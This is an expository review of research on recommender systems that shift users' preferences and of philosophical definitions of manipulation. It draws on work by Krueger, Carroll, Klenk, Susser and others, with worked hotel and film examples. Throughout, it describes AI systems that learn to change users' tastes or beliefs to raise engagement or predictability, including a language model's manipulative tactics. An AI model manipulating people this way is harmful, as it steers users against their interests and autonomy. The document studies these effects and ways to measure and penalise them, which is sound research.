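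The outcome is a poor substitute for this test because, in the three-item example, a system that shows the two highest scores narrows the user's history just as a manipulative one might. A system that repeatedly gives up likely clicks now and gets more of them later is more suspicious. But it might only be exploring, so an investigator would also have to check whether it learned anything from the recommendations that lost those clicks.

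Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that an engineer can accidentally expose a system to an incentive to change its users. A recommender whose goal is to predict clicks can improve its performance by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "present" if doing so would improve performance, "hidden" if the learning method would not reveal this even with unlimited training, and "pursued" if the system actually changes users.

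Making a system ignore the future may not hide the incentive to change what users want. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach with a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. A learner that ignores the future should never cooperate, and with ordinary training, such learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners often began to cooperate, although each was still set to ignore the future, because selection favoured those whose earlier choices had left them better off.

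The same thing happened in a toy news service. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selecting the best of 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection led to larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders learned to improve their predictions by changing users' interests or the mix of users.

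Companies routinely compare versions of a feed and keep the one with the most engagement after a few weeks. This could favour a version that changes its users' tastes, even if every version optimises only for the next click. In both simulations, however, the researchers built the taste changes into the simulated users, so the results show only that learning systems can find and use such an effect if it exists.

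### Has she changed, or found out what she likes?

A user who watches only crime dramas after a year on a streaming service may have acquired a taste for them, or she may have liked them all along and needed the year to find out. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) shows that learning about her own tastes can narrow what a user watches in the same way, even if those tastes never change and she has no recommender.

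In their example, four films sit in a circle, each with two similar neighbours and a less similar film opposite. The user expects every film to be worth 0 to her and is equally unsure about all of them. She tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. Since similar films tend to have similar values, she now expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the film opposite. She is also less unsure about the neighbours, so she watches one of them next.

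If the first film is worth −0.5 instead, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the film opposite. A user who doesn't mind risk chooses the film opposite, but one who dislikes risk enough stays close to the film she disliked, because she has a better idea of what to expect there.

In simulations with 200 items and 20 picks per user, users without recommendations chose increasingly similar items. Recommendations reduced this narrowing by telling users about items they would otherwise have been wary of, but also made different users' choices more alike. Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommendations, those with less varied choices tended to be better off, because users who liked an item kept choosing similar ones, while those who were disappointed tried something different.

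Agarwal and Brown's scores can therefore be interpreted in two ways. An item's score may rise with past picks because the user's preferences have changed and she values it more, or because her beliefs have changed and she has learned that it is good.

Even if a user's tastes are fixed, a recommender can still affect how well she comes to know them. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, studied this using MovieLens ratings from 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films. For each person, they simulated one user who chose films based on what she had learned about her tastes from earlier films, and another who always followed a personalised recommendation. Both were limited to films that the real person had rated, so that the rating could stand in for how much the simulated user enjoyed each film.

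The user who followed recommendations got better films but learned less about her own tastes. When she had to choose alone from 20 test films, she did worse than the user who had always chosen for herself. Following was still sensible, because the recommender used other people's ratings to predict qualities she couldn't see in advance. It did better than even a user who knew exactly how much she cared about each of the 50 most common tags, such as "great ending". Switching the recommender off at random 30% of the time let her learn almost as much as the independent user, while reducing her enjoyment only slightly. These results come from simulated learning based on real ratings, and the method assumes that users' true tastes don't change.

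A provider can also slow this learning by choosing which experiences go together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer's enjoyment of a product as the sum of what she gets from each feature, plus some random variation. She estimates how much she likes each feature by fitting a linear regression to her own experiences.

Suppose a viewer watches nine Danish thrillers and one Danish comedy, and her enjoyment depends only on whether a film is Danish and whether it is a thriller, plus some random variation. She will know quite precisely how much she enjoys Danish thrillers, but not how much of that enjoyment comes from each feature. The variance of her estimate of how much being a thriller adds is about 1.1 times the variance of the random variation in her enjoyment of a single film. If she had watched five Danish comedies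 and five American thrillers instead, it would have been 0.2 times.

A user can watch any number of Danish thrillers and still misjudge both Danish films and thrillers. If she overrates Danish films by 2 and underrates thrillers by 2, the errors cancel and each Danish thriller is on average exactly as good as she expects, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. A provider who knows her errors can keep selling her products like these without correcting those errors.

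Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider who knows nothing about a user's tastes or errors can still slow her learning about her own tastes, most effectively by offering more of the combinations that already dominate her history. A recommender biased towards popular items would do this. The provider can speed up her learning by breaking up the usual combinations, for example with a Danish comedy or an American thriller. The results are theoretical, but they show that a recommender can still be at fault when a user is only discovering tastes that never change, because she can spend years with a mistaken idea of them.

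### Which observations would tell the two apart

A user's choices may narrow because the recommendations changed what she wants or because they helped her learn what she already wanted. Narrower choices can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict them. An effect that lasts after the options are no longer shown can't either, because what a user learns about herself also lasts. An investigator needs observations for which the two explanations make different predictions.

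| Observation | If she is discovering her tastes | If her tastes are changing |
|---|---|---|
| She picks something and dislikes it | She expects less from it and from similar items | She may grow fonder of it anyway |
| She rates items she already knows well | Her ratings stay about the same | Her ratings can move with what she has been shown |
| She gets accurate information about an unfamiliar item | This can replace some of the exposure | It may not have the same effect as exposure |
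| She spends months on other things | She still knows what she liked | Her liking may fade |

In the three-item model, picking an item raises its score whether or not the user enjoyed it. Disappointing items test this assumption best, because a user who learns from experience should react to the difference between what she expected and what she got. The service would have to ask her what she expects beforehand and what she thought afterwards. Her next click wouldn't be enough, because a user who dislikes risk may keep choosing films similar to one that disappointed her.

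Ratings of familiar items test the discovery explanation more directly. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, viewers know exactly how much they value a film once they have watched it, so a later change in that value can't be due to discovery. Real ratings are noisier, since people forget films, tire of them and rate them in different moods. To allow for this, an experiment could recruit people who already know both comedies and thrillers well and randomly assign some of them to get mostly comedies for several months. If the groups' ratings then differed for films they had all seen before the experiment, neither noise nor discovery would be a likely explanation.

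None of the models above can show which explanation is right, because each assumes one from the start. Both can also be true of the same person, who may discover that she likes crime dramas and then grow fonder of them with every series she watches. Even if an experiment showed that her tastes had changed, researchers would have to compare her with people who had a different recommender or none to tell whether hers was the cause, since tastes also change without one.

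## What separates informing a choice from manipulating it?

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Much of the influence that falls between these two is harmless. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer little evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day, but few people would call that manipulation. A definition therefore has to identify which of these influences are manipulative, and the same set of recommendations can be manipulative under one of the main definitions but not under another.

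Consider a traveller using a booking site that has room for three hotels. The Harbour would suit her best, and the Garden would suit her fairly well. The site might show her any of these displays:

1. An honest best set. The site shows the three hotels from which she can expect to do best. She books the Harbour.
2. An omission. The Harbour pays no commission, so the site leaves it out, like the platform that hid its users' favourite items in the earlier commission example. Everything the site says about the other hotels is true. She books the Garden.
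3. A decoy. This time the Harbour pays the highest commission. The traveller would be torn between the Harbour and the Garden, so the site adds the Pier, which costs more than the Harbour and is further from the beach. The comparison makes her settle on the Harbour.
4. A disclosed promotion. The site puts the Garden first, with a label explaining that the hotel paid for this position. The Harbour comes next. She reads the label and understands it, but she books the Garden because she reaches it first. She would have booked the Harbour if it had been on top.

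Suppose for now that people at the company designed each display on purpose.

### The main definitions

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. A manager at a car dealership who wants her staff to work late can change their options by offering overtime pay or threatening to fire them. She can also change how they understand their options by arguing that more customers come on summer evenings. The staff can see both kinds of influence and take them into account when they decide. A manipulator influences people without their knowledge, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a bias, an emotion or a lack of information. The influence is more worrying if it targets one person's particular weaknesses, but it doesn't have to do so to count as manipulation.

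Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means causing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly any everyday tactic works that way, so Massimo Renzo proposes that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. The person then fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

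Trickery leads a person into a faulty state of mind. Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these ideals.

Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, makes it harder to refuse but still leaves the person a real choice. Noggle has since argued that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against one's own better judgement.

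Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks instead at how the manipulator chooses a method. The manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for doing it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, calls this the indifference criterion and applies it to software as well as people. By this criterion, a recommender functions manipulatively if it shows whatever holds attention and showing people reasons is not part of its function.

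Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition. They describe four properties, or axes, that a definition might use:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it had planned how the influence would serve its objective, so the influence is no accident.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
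- Harm: on balance, she would have been better off without the influence.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting information. They needed the definition for experiments with a language model. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how a choice is set up.

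None of these writers discusses the four hotel displays, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. The row for the four axes requires all four properties.

| Definition | Honest best set | Omission | Decoy | Disclosed promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Interfering with her response to reasons | No | Yes | Yes | No |
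| Trickery | No | Depends on what she assumes | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All four axes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Definition of Akbulut and colleagues | No | Unclear | Probably | No |

The traveller deliberates in every case, so no display literally bypasses her reason. None pressures her either, because she can turn down any hotel without penalty. Pressure matters more for designs such as the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel.

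Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of a book on manipulation, reviews the main attempts and finds difficulties with all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This approach suits recommender systems because different features need different remedies. Klenk notes that a disclaimer might reveal a hidden influence but do nothing about other kinds of manipulation.

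### Is every ranking a hidden influence?

Hardly anyone knows how a booking site ranks hotels. If an influence is covert whenever people don't understand how it works, then even a site that honestly shows the best set of hotels is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues observe that many AI systems may already count as covert for this reason.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar objection about the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. He asked whether, if manipulation is hidden influence, the government must also explain the psychology that makes the pictures effective. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on assumptions that are usually reliable. A smoker doesn't need to know any psychology to see that health officials want to put him off smoking by informing and frightening him. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the same warnings so that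 smokers would turn to drink, smokers would be wrong about why the warnings were there and could rightly feel manipulated.

The same reply shows that the honest best set isn't manipulative. The traveller doesn't know the formula, but she correctly assumes that the site chose hotels likely to suit her. In the omission case, she makes the same assumption and is wrong. So the purpose of the selection has to be at least roughly clear to the user, even if the formula is not.

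This is a good answer to the charge that all ranking is manipulative, but it makes manipulation depend on what users can reasonably assume. If every booking site left out hotels that paid no commission, and everyone knew it, users could no longer reasonably assume that those hotels were included. The omission would then no longer count as hidden, and the practice would stop counting as manipulative because it had become common.

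Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and that even engineers may not understand what a model has learned. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. For the booking site, researchers could ask users whether a hotel that pays no commission can appear on the page, and check their answers.

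### Can a site manipulate people openly?

Susser and colleagues think that tempting someone openly is not manipulation. In one of their examples, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends tempt you with the finest martinis. You know what they are doing, and the decision is yours whether or not you can resist. If you can't, they have coerced you, and if you can but drink anyway, you have acted on a bad reason.

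Susser and colleagues apply the same test to Uber's methods of keeping its drivers on the road. Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predictions, and Susser and colleagues consider this clearly manipulative because it misled the drivers. Uber also told drivers who were about to stop that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. These messages exploited people's fondness for reaching goals, even arbitrary ones, but Susser and colleagues conclude that they were not manipulative, since drivers could see what Uber was doing. Their verdict could change if Uber secretly timed such messages for when a driver had bills to pay.

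Klenk thinks this misses some cases of manipulation. In one of his examples, Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk considers this manipulation, and finds it especially pernicious that the advertisements affect her even though she knows why she is seeing them.

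Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. Whether a salesman is manipulative would then depend on how alert his customer is, and sometimes on luck. Klenk fears that this view shifts responsibility onto victims and would lead governments to teach people to spot tricks when they should be regulating those who use them.

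Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A hidden trick is still a manipulative practice if one customer sees through it, so a regulator could ban it without waiting for a victim. But this distinction doesn't cover Zaire's case. Nobody hid anything from her, so Susser and colleagues would have to say that whatever is wrong with the advertisements isn't manipulation.

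The disclosed promotion raises the same issue in a milder form. The traveller can see from the label why the Garden comes first, so she has no reason to think that the site considers it the best hotel for her. But she still books it because she reaches it first. The label removes the information effect of the top position but not the steering.

On Klenk's criterion this is manipulation, because the site chose the position for the money, whether or not that position would reveal any reason to book the Garden. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and leaves open whether a given case is wrong. In the ordinary, critical sense of the word, the verdict seems too strict when the listing is clearly labelled and a better hotel is directly below it. It would be more plausible if the label were in tiny print or the Harbour were on the tenth page.

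### What if the trick helps?

The decoy leads the traveller to the best hotel for her. Considering the four axes separately shows why a definition based on harm treats this case so differently from one based on covertness.

| Axis | Honest best set | Omission | Decoy | Disclosed promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
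| Harm | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Incentive and intent don't distinguish the displays, because the honest site also gains from satisfying customers and plans its display to do so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

Covertness and harm both distinguish the displays, but in different ways. The decoy is covert but leaves the traveller better off, and the disclosed promotion leaves them worse off. Only the omission is both covert and harmful, and its harm depends on the baseline, as in the commission example.

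According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. In the entry's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be justified, but it would still have been better to help her some other way, so something seems to count against the manipulation even though she benefits.

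Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation itself as a harm. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether that person changes her mind and is worse off for it. By this distinction, the decoy causes a process harm but no outcome harm. A defender of the harm test could adopt this view, but could then no longer use harm to recognise manipulation, because one must already know that the decoy is manipulative to know that it causes a process harm.

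In experiments with a language model, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change what people believed or did. Neither the frequency of the tactics nor their effect can therefore be reliably inferred from the other.

The traveller's mistake is in how she chose, even if she ends up in the right hotel. Her beliefs about all three hotels are true, but she chose the Harbour because it was better than the Pier, which is no reason to think it better than the Garden. On Noggle's 1996 account, her attention went to something that didn't matter for the choice. On Renzo's, she did what she had reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The verdict would change if she learned something relevant from the Pier, for example that hotels near the beach usually cost more than the Harbour does.

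Akbulut and colleagues' definition doesn't fully settle whether the decoy is manipulative. Adding the Pier changes how the choice is set up, which they class as nudging, but it also exploits a bias, which they class as manipulation. For such cases, Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

The site has three places to fill, so it has to show something next to the Harbour and will influence the traveller somehow, but it doesn't have to choose the third hotel for its power to mislead her. People often defend nudges on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones, on a crowded subway train to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

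### What if nobody intended it?

Now suppose that no person chose the Pier. A reranking model learned from past bookings that lists like this one sell more rooms, and nobody at the company has noticed. The traveller sees the same three hotels and makes the same mistake. But Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone hides it on purpose, and many trickery accounts require that someone means to mislead her, so on those views the display is no longer manipulative.

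The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to respond. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and accept that the model doesn't manipulate anyone. One can say that software manipulates in a looser sense of the word. Or one can blame the designers for not taking enough care. Marcia Baron's account of human manipulation provides a precedent for this last view. She argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it.

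Another approach is to look for something like intent in the model. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which a system intends an action if three conditions hold:

1. The system performed the action.
2. It could have done something else.
3. By its own model of the world and its own goals, no alternative had a higher expected value.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because many trained systems have no explicit model of the world that an investigator could read. Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for taste changes. They would retrain the model on simulated travellers whom decoys don't affect, then see whether it still uses decoys. If it stops, however, we would learn more about the training process than about the model.

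Ignoring intent altogether also causes a problem, because accidents then count as manipulation. A model that tries out hotels at random will occasionally put a decoy beside a good one. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that calls this manipulation is too lax, even if the system would profit from the accident.

Klenk developed his criterion partly for cases like this. He discusses website tools that test several designs on visitors and automatically adopt the one that sells most. If the winning design relies on a trick, the website's owner has acted manipulatively even if he never thought of deceiving anyone, because he wanted whatever worked and didn't care how.

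Klenk's criterion seems to condemn any system trained on clicks. Suppose a click-trained model shows the traveller the same three hotels as the honest site. The site chose them because they would suit her, and the model chose them because similar travellers click on them. Under Klenk's criterion, the model's display is manipulative and the site's is not, even though the two are identical. Klenk sees a similar danger for generative AI. If every such system counted as manipulative, the criterion would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

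He suggests comparing what the system showed with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. A difference between the two is a sign of indifference to revealing reasons. The click-trained model passes when it shows the same hotels as the honest site, and fails when it adds the Pier. This comparison makes the criterion usable, but changes it from a test of why the system chose a display to a test of which display it chose. Someone must also work out what the honest display would have been.

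A company that trains on clicks isn't necessarily indifferent. It might use clicks because it has checked that they usually lead to stays people enjoy, and correct the model where they don't. Carroll and colleagues report that social media companies have had to push clickbait and angry posts down their rankings. This suggests that ordinary training can reward such posts, and that an operator can care about more than clicks.

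### Why omission is the hardest case

The traveller in the omission example, like the users in the commission example, reads nothing false and picks the best option she can see. She has no false belief about the Harbour because she has never heard of it. Anyone who explains manipulation by false beliefs therefore has to find a false belief about something else.

The most obvious false belief she could have is about the list. If the page is headed "Best hotels for you", she will probably believe that no other hotel on the site would suit her better. Carroll and colleagues note that a true statement can mislead by what it implies, as when someone who doesn't want you to fly tells you about recent plane crashes. But if the page has no heading and she never thinks about how the site chose the hotels, she may have no belief about the list. Her loss is the same, yet the trickery account no longer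 clearly applies. Klenk suggests that leaving someone with no view of one's real aims can plausibly count as deception in a broad sense. That would cover her case, but it extends deception well beyond causing false beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender has coercive power over people who depend on it, because it can hide results for its own purposes. But people who are coerced normally know it, and give in because they see that the alternatives are worse. The traveller doesn't know that she has lost anything, and she could still book a room at the Harbour by telephone if she knew it existed. The site has limited her options by limiting what she knows, so the omission can't be neatly classed as affecting only her options or only her beliefs. The definition of Akbulut and colleagues therefore gives no clear answer, because it depends on whether leaving out the Harbour misrepresents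 the choice or restricts it.

Akbulut and colleagues did not test this in their experiments. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered topics in public policy, finance and health. Some discussed a topic with the language model, which argued for one side. Others only read information cards, which the researchers had also chosen to favour one side. The comparison therefore shows how much the conversation added to a one-sided selection of facts, but it doesn't show the effect of the selection itself, which is how a recommender exerts most of its influence.

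Klenk's account doesn't require a false belief, but his 2021 definition still misses some cases of manipulation by omission. Under that definition, what matters is only whether the manipulator cares about revealing reasons to do what he wants. A site could give the traveller every good reason to book the Garden, and refuse to promote it if there were none, while hiding the Harbour. Because the site would care about revealing her reasons to book the Garden, its conduct would not count as manipulation. The 2024 version does better because it depends on what explains the choice of method, and the site left out the Harbour to earn the commission, not to reveal reasons.

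Even honest persuasion can leave things out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) examines a person who argues for a view she believes is true and justified, while knowing of other accurate evidence. A recommender is in a similar position every time it fills a screen. The honest site also left out hundreds of hotels, so omitting something the user would have wanted to know about can't be enough to make a display manipulative.

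The difference has to lie in why the site left the hotel out and what the traveller was entitled to expect. Patricia Greenspan, in a proposal mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary. The Garden's own website doesn't mention the Harbour, and no visitor would feel manipulated on finding out. But a site that offers to find the traveller a hotel has a different role, and when it hides the Harbour for a commission, it fails to do what she came to it for.

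## Can an unwanted preference shift be told from a natural one?

Researchers can estimate how far a recommender moves users' tastes from a chosen baseline, but the estimate alone does not show whether the shift was unwanted. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for comparing the tastes users would develop under a new recommender with the tastes they would otherwise have had. A company could use the method before releasing the recommender, with only its records of what it showed users and what they picked.

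### Estimating tastes from the logs

The method describes each item by a list of features and each user by a list of weights for those features. An item's value to a user is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. Her weights can change after every recommendation set, and the researchers do not assume they know how. They do assume that, given her weights, she chooses by a version of Luce's rule, so she is more likely to pick items she values more.

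1. A neural network reads the sets a user has seen and the items she picked, and estimates her current weights.
2. The choice rule turns these weights into a prediction of her next pick. The network learns by comparing its predictions with real picks, so nobody has to observe the weights directly.
3. To try out a new recommender, the software shows its sets to a simulated user, draws a pick from the prediction, adds it to her history and repeats.

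The old recommender has already influenced the people in the logs. A second network therefore uses their later choices to infer the tastes they probably started with. The simulation can then restart from those tastes with a different recommender.

### Measuring the distance from a "safe" shift

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They name a few courses of change that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

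D = sum over times t of the average of [x(t) · u(t) − x(t) · u_safe(t)]

Here x(t) is the item the user picks at time t, u(t) represents her tastes at that time under the recommender, and u_safe(t) represents the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. The dot stands for the multiplying and adding described above. The formula measures how much less she would have valued the items she picked if her tastes had followed the safe shift.

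The simplest safe shift is no change, so u_safe always equals the user's initial preferences. The Preference Shift measure in the Mirror simulations also uses initial preferences as its baseline. The other option is to use what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see the whole catalogue and fully control how her tastes developed. No such user exists, so the researchers use the tastes that people would develop if a recommender showed them items at random.

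Suppose a viewer watches one thriller a month on a service that mostly shows thrillers. At the start, she valued a thriller at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Month | Value to her now | Value by her initial tastes | Value by her natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 12 | 15 |

Her tastes are 21 − 12 = 9 away from her initial tastes and 21 − 15 = 6 away from her natural tastes, so 3 of the 9, or a third of the change, would have happened anyway.

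The formula counts only what she picks, so it can miss changes in her tastes. Her liking for comedies might have fallen from 6 to 1 over the same months without adding to the distance. If she then picks a comedy in the fourth month, it is worth 1 to her now and would have been worth 6 under either baseline. That pick adds −5 to each distance, lowering them to 4 and 1, even though her tastes have moved further than before. A low distance means that her picks would have suited her baseline tastes, which may still differ greatly from her current ones.

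### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could check. Each user's taste and each item was an angle on a circle. Users' tastes started near 130°. The researchers made users with tastes near 80° choose more predictably, and those with tastes near 270° much more predictably, which made both easier to satisfy. They also made users' tastes drift towards those that the users expected their feed to serve well.

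Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove them to 270° instead. One that maximised only immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The researchers then trained penalised versions of both. Subtracting a times the distance from initial tastes and b times the distance from natural tastes gives:

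E − a(E − I) − b(E − N) = (1 − a − b)E + aI + bN

E, I and N are the total values of the user's picks, judged by her current, initial and natural tastes respectively. The researchers weighted the three totals equally, so a and b are both one third.

| Recommender | Current tastes (E) | Initial tastes (I) | Natural tastes (N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
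| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The sum was 35% worse for reinforcement learning than for the short-sighted recommender, and 40% worse for the short-sighted recommender than for penalised reinforcement learning. The distance from natural tastes was 8.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.70 for the short-sighted recommender and 0.71 for penalised reinforcement learning.

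The 40% is weak evidence that users were better off, because the sum is exactly what the penalised recommender had learned to maximise. It does show that the training worked. The penalty also reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by 30%, to less than the ordinary short-sighted recommender achieved.

All of these figures use the users' true tastes. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the sizes of the figures were far off. For the unpenalised system, the estimated distance from natural tastes was 3.53, less than half the true figure. A company could probably use such estimates to choose between two recommenders, but it would be unwise to use them to trigger an alarm at a fixed distance, such as 5. Even the ranking might not carry over to real people, since the researchers designed the simulation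 so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender.

### Is a random recommender the same as none?

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call penalising unwanted preference shifts promising but find the execution lacking, partly because it uses random recommendations as the standard for a natural shift.

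A random recommender also changes users' preferences. In the earlier three-item model, a user had chosen item 1 in 80% of her past picks. If the system showed her random pairs, item 1 would be missing a third of the time, and she would pick it only 50% of the time. Her habit would keep weakening until she picked all three items about equally often. Measured against this baseline, a service that preserved most of her habit would count as shifting her preferences.

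The baseline also depends on the catalogue. If a company fills its catalogue with thrillers, random recommendations will be mostly thrillers, and a growing taste for them will look natural. And people without a recommender find films by asking friends, reading reviews, searching for titles or using another service, rather than at random. A company could come closer to this by turning recommendations off for randomly chosen users, since people who choose to turn them off may differ from those who don't.

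### What if the natural course is worse?

Even with a better stand-in for "no recommender", the baseline itself may be bad for the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight goals that an AI system could pursue when people's preferences change, including goals based on initial and natural preferences. They find that each goal either allows influence that seems objectionable or makes the system so cautious that it can do little.

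In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first he would never want to see any, but once converted he would always want to see it. If the system serves his initial preferences, it won't show him any. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies and draw him back if he starts to lose interest. The paper calls this lock-in. It would also affect a user who discovers opera at forty, because a system that served only her initial tastes would have no incentive to help her learn to like it.

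Natural preferences allow only the growth that would have happened anyway. They can also justify pushing someone into a life he will hate. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would dislike being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so a system that serves his natural preferences will urge him to become a poet and then keep him writing after he has come to hate it.

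In other cases the natural course is plainly harmful. Kanwal and Tran (2026) acknowledge in *Constructive Alignment* that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when, for example, someone's existing preferences reflect addiction. A recommender that helped a gambler lose interest in betting would move him far from that baseline, while one that kept him betting might not move him from it at all.

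Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. If we kept all the numbers in Bob's case but replaced the conspiracy videos with exercises that a patient hates until she gets used to them and then values highly, many people would want the system to influence her. The calculation is the same in both cases, so any difference in legitimacy has to come from outside it.

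The paper's own proposal avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. A system may influence her only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she could come to have. This form of consent is so demanding that the system must do nothing in Bob's case, because his preferences before and after his conversion agree on nothing. It must also leave the exercise patient alone.

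### The assumption about choice

The distance calculation also depends on the assumed choice rule. Earlier results showed that clicks are compatible with almost any preferences unless the analyst assumes something about attention and beliefs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a related proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour unless the observer makes normative assumptions.

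If the rule leaves out the effect of position, for example, a service that moves thrillers to the top of the screen will seem to have given its users a taste for thrillers. The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real change of taste to the layout.

Carroll and colleagues tested a choice rule that was wrong only about how randomly users with different tastes chose, and the estimates remained nearly as good. A larger error of the same sort gave worse results, and the test did not cover users who pick whatever is on top. They suggest comparing choice rules by how well they predict real picks. This can expose a bad rule, but two rules that predict equally well may still imply different preferences.

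In this method, a preference is whatever explains the user's behaviour at the time, which could include a belief. If a viewer only discovers that she already liked thrillers, the distance will rise just as it would if the service had changed her taste.

### Asking what kind of change she wants

Two viewers could have the same history and the same distance of 9. One has always wanted to enjoy thrillers because her husband loves them. The other thinks thrillers waste her evenings and wishes she could stop watching them. Ashton and Franklin argue that only users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, can distinguish a welcome shift from an unwelcome one.

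People can have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone may like a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and be unhappy about that. A meta-preference can also concern the future. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to like them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept mushroom recipes from him would match his current tastes but wouldn't help him develop the one he wants.

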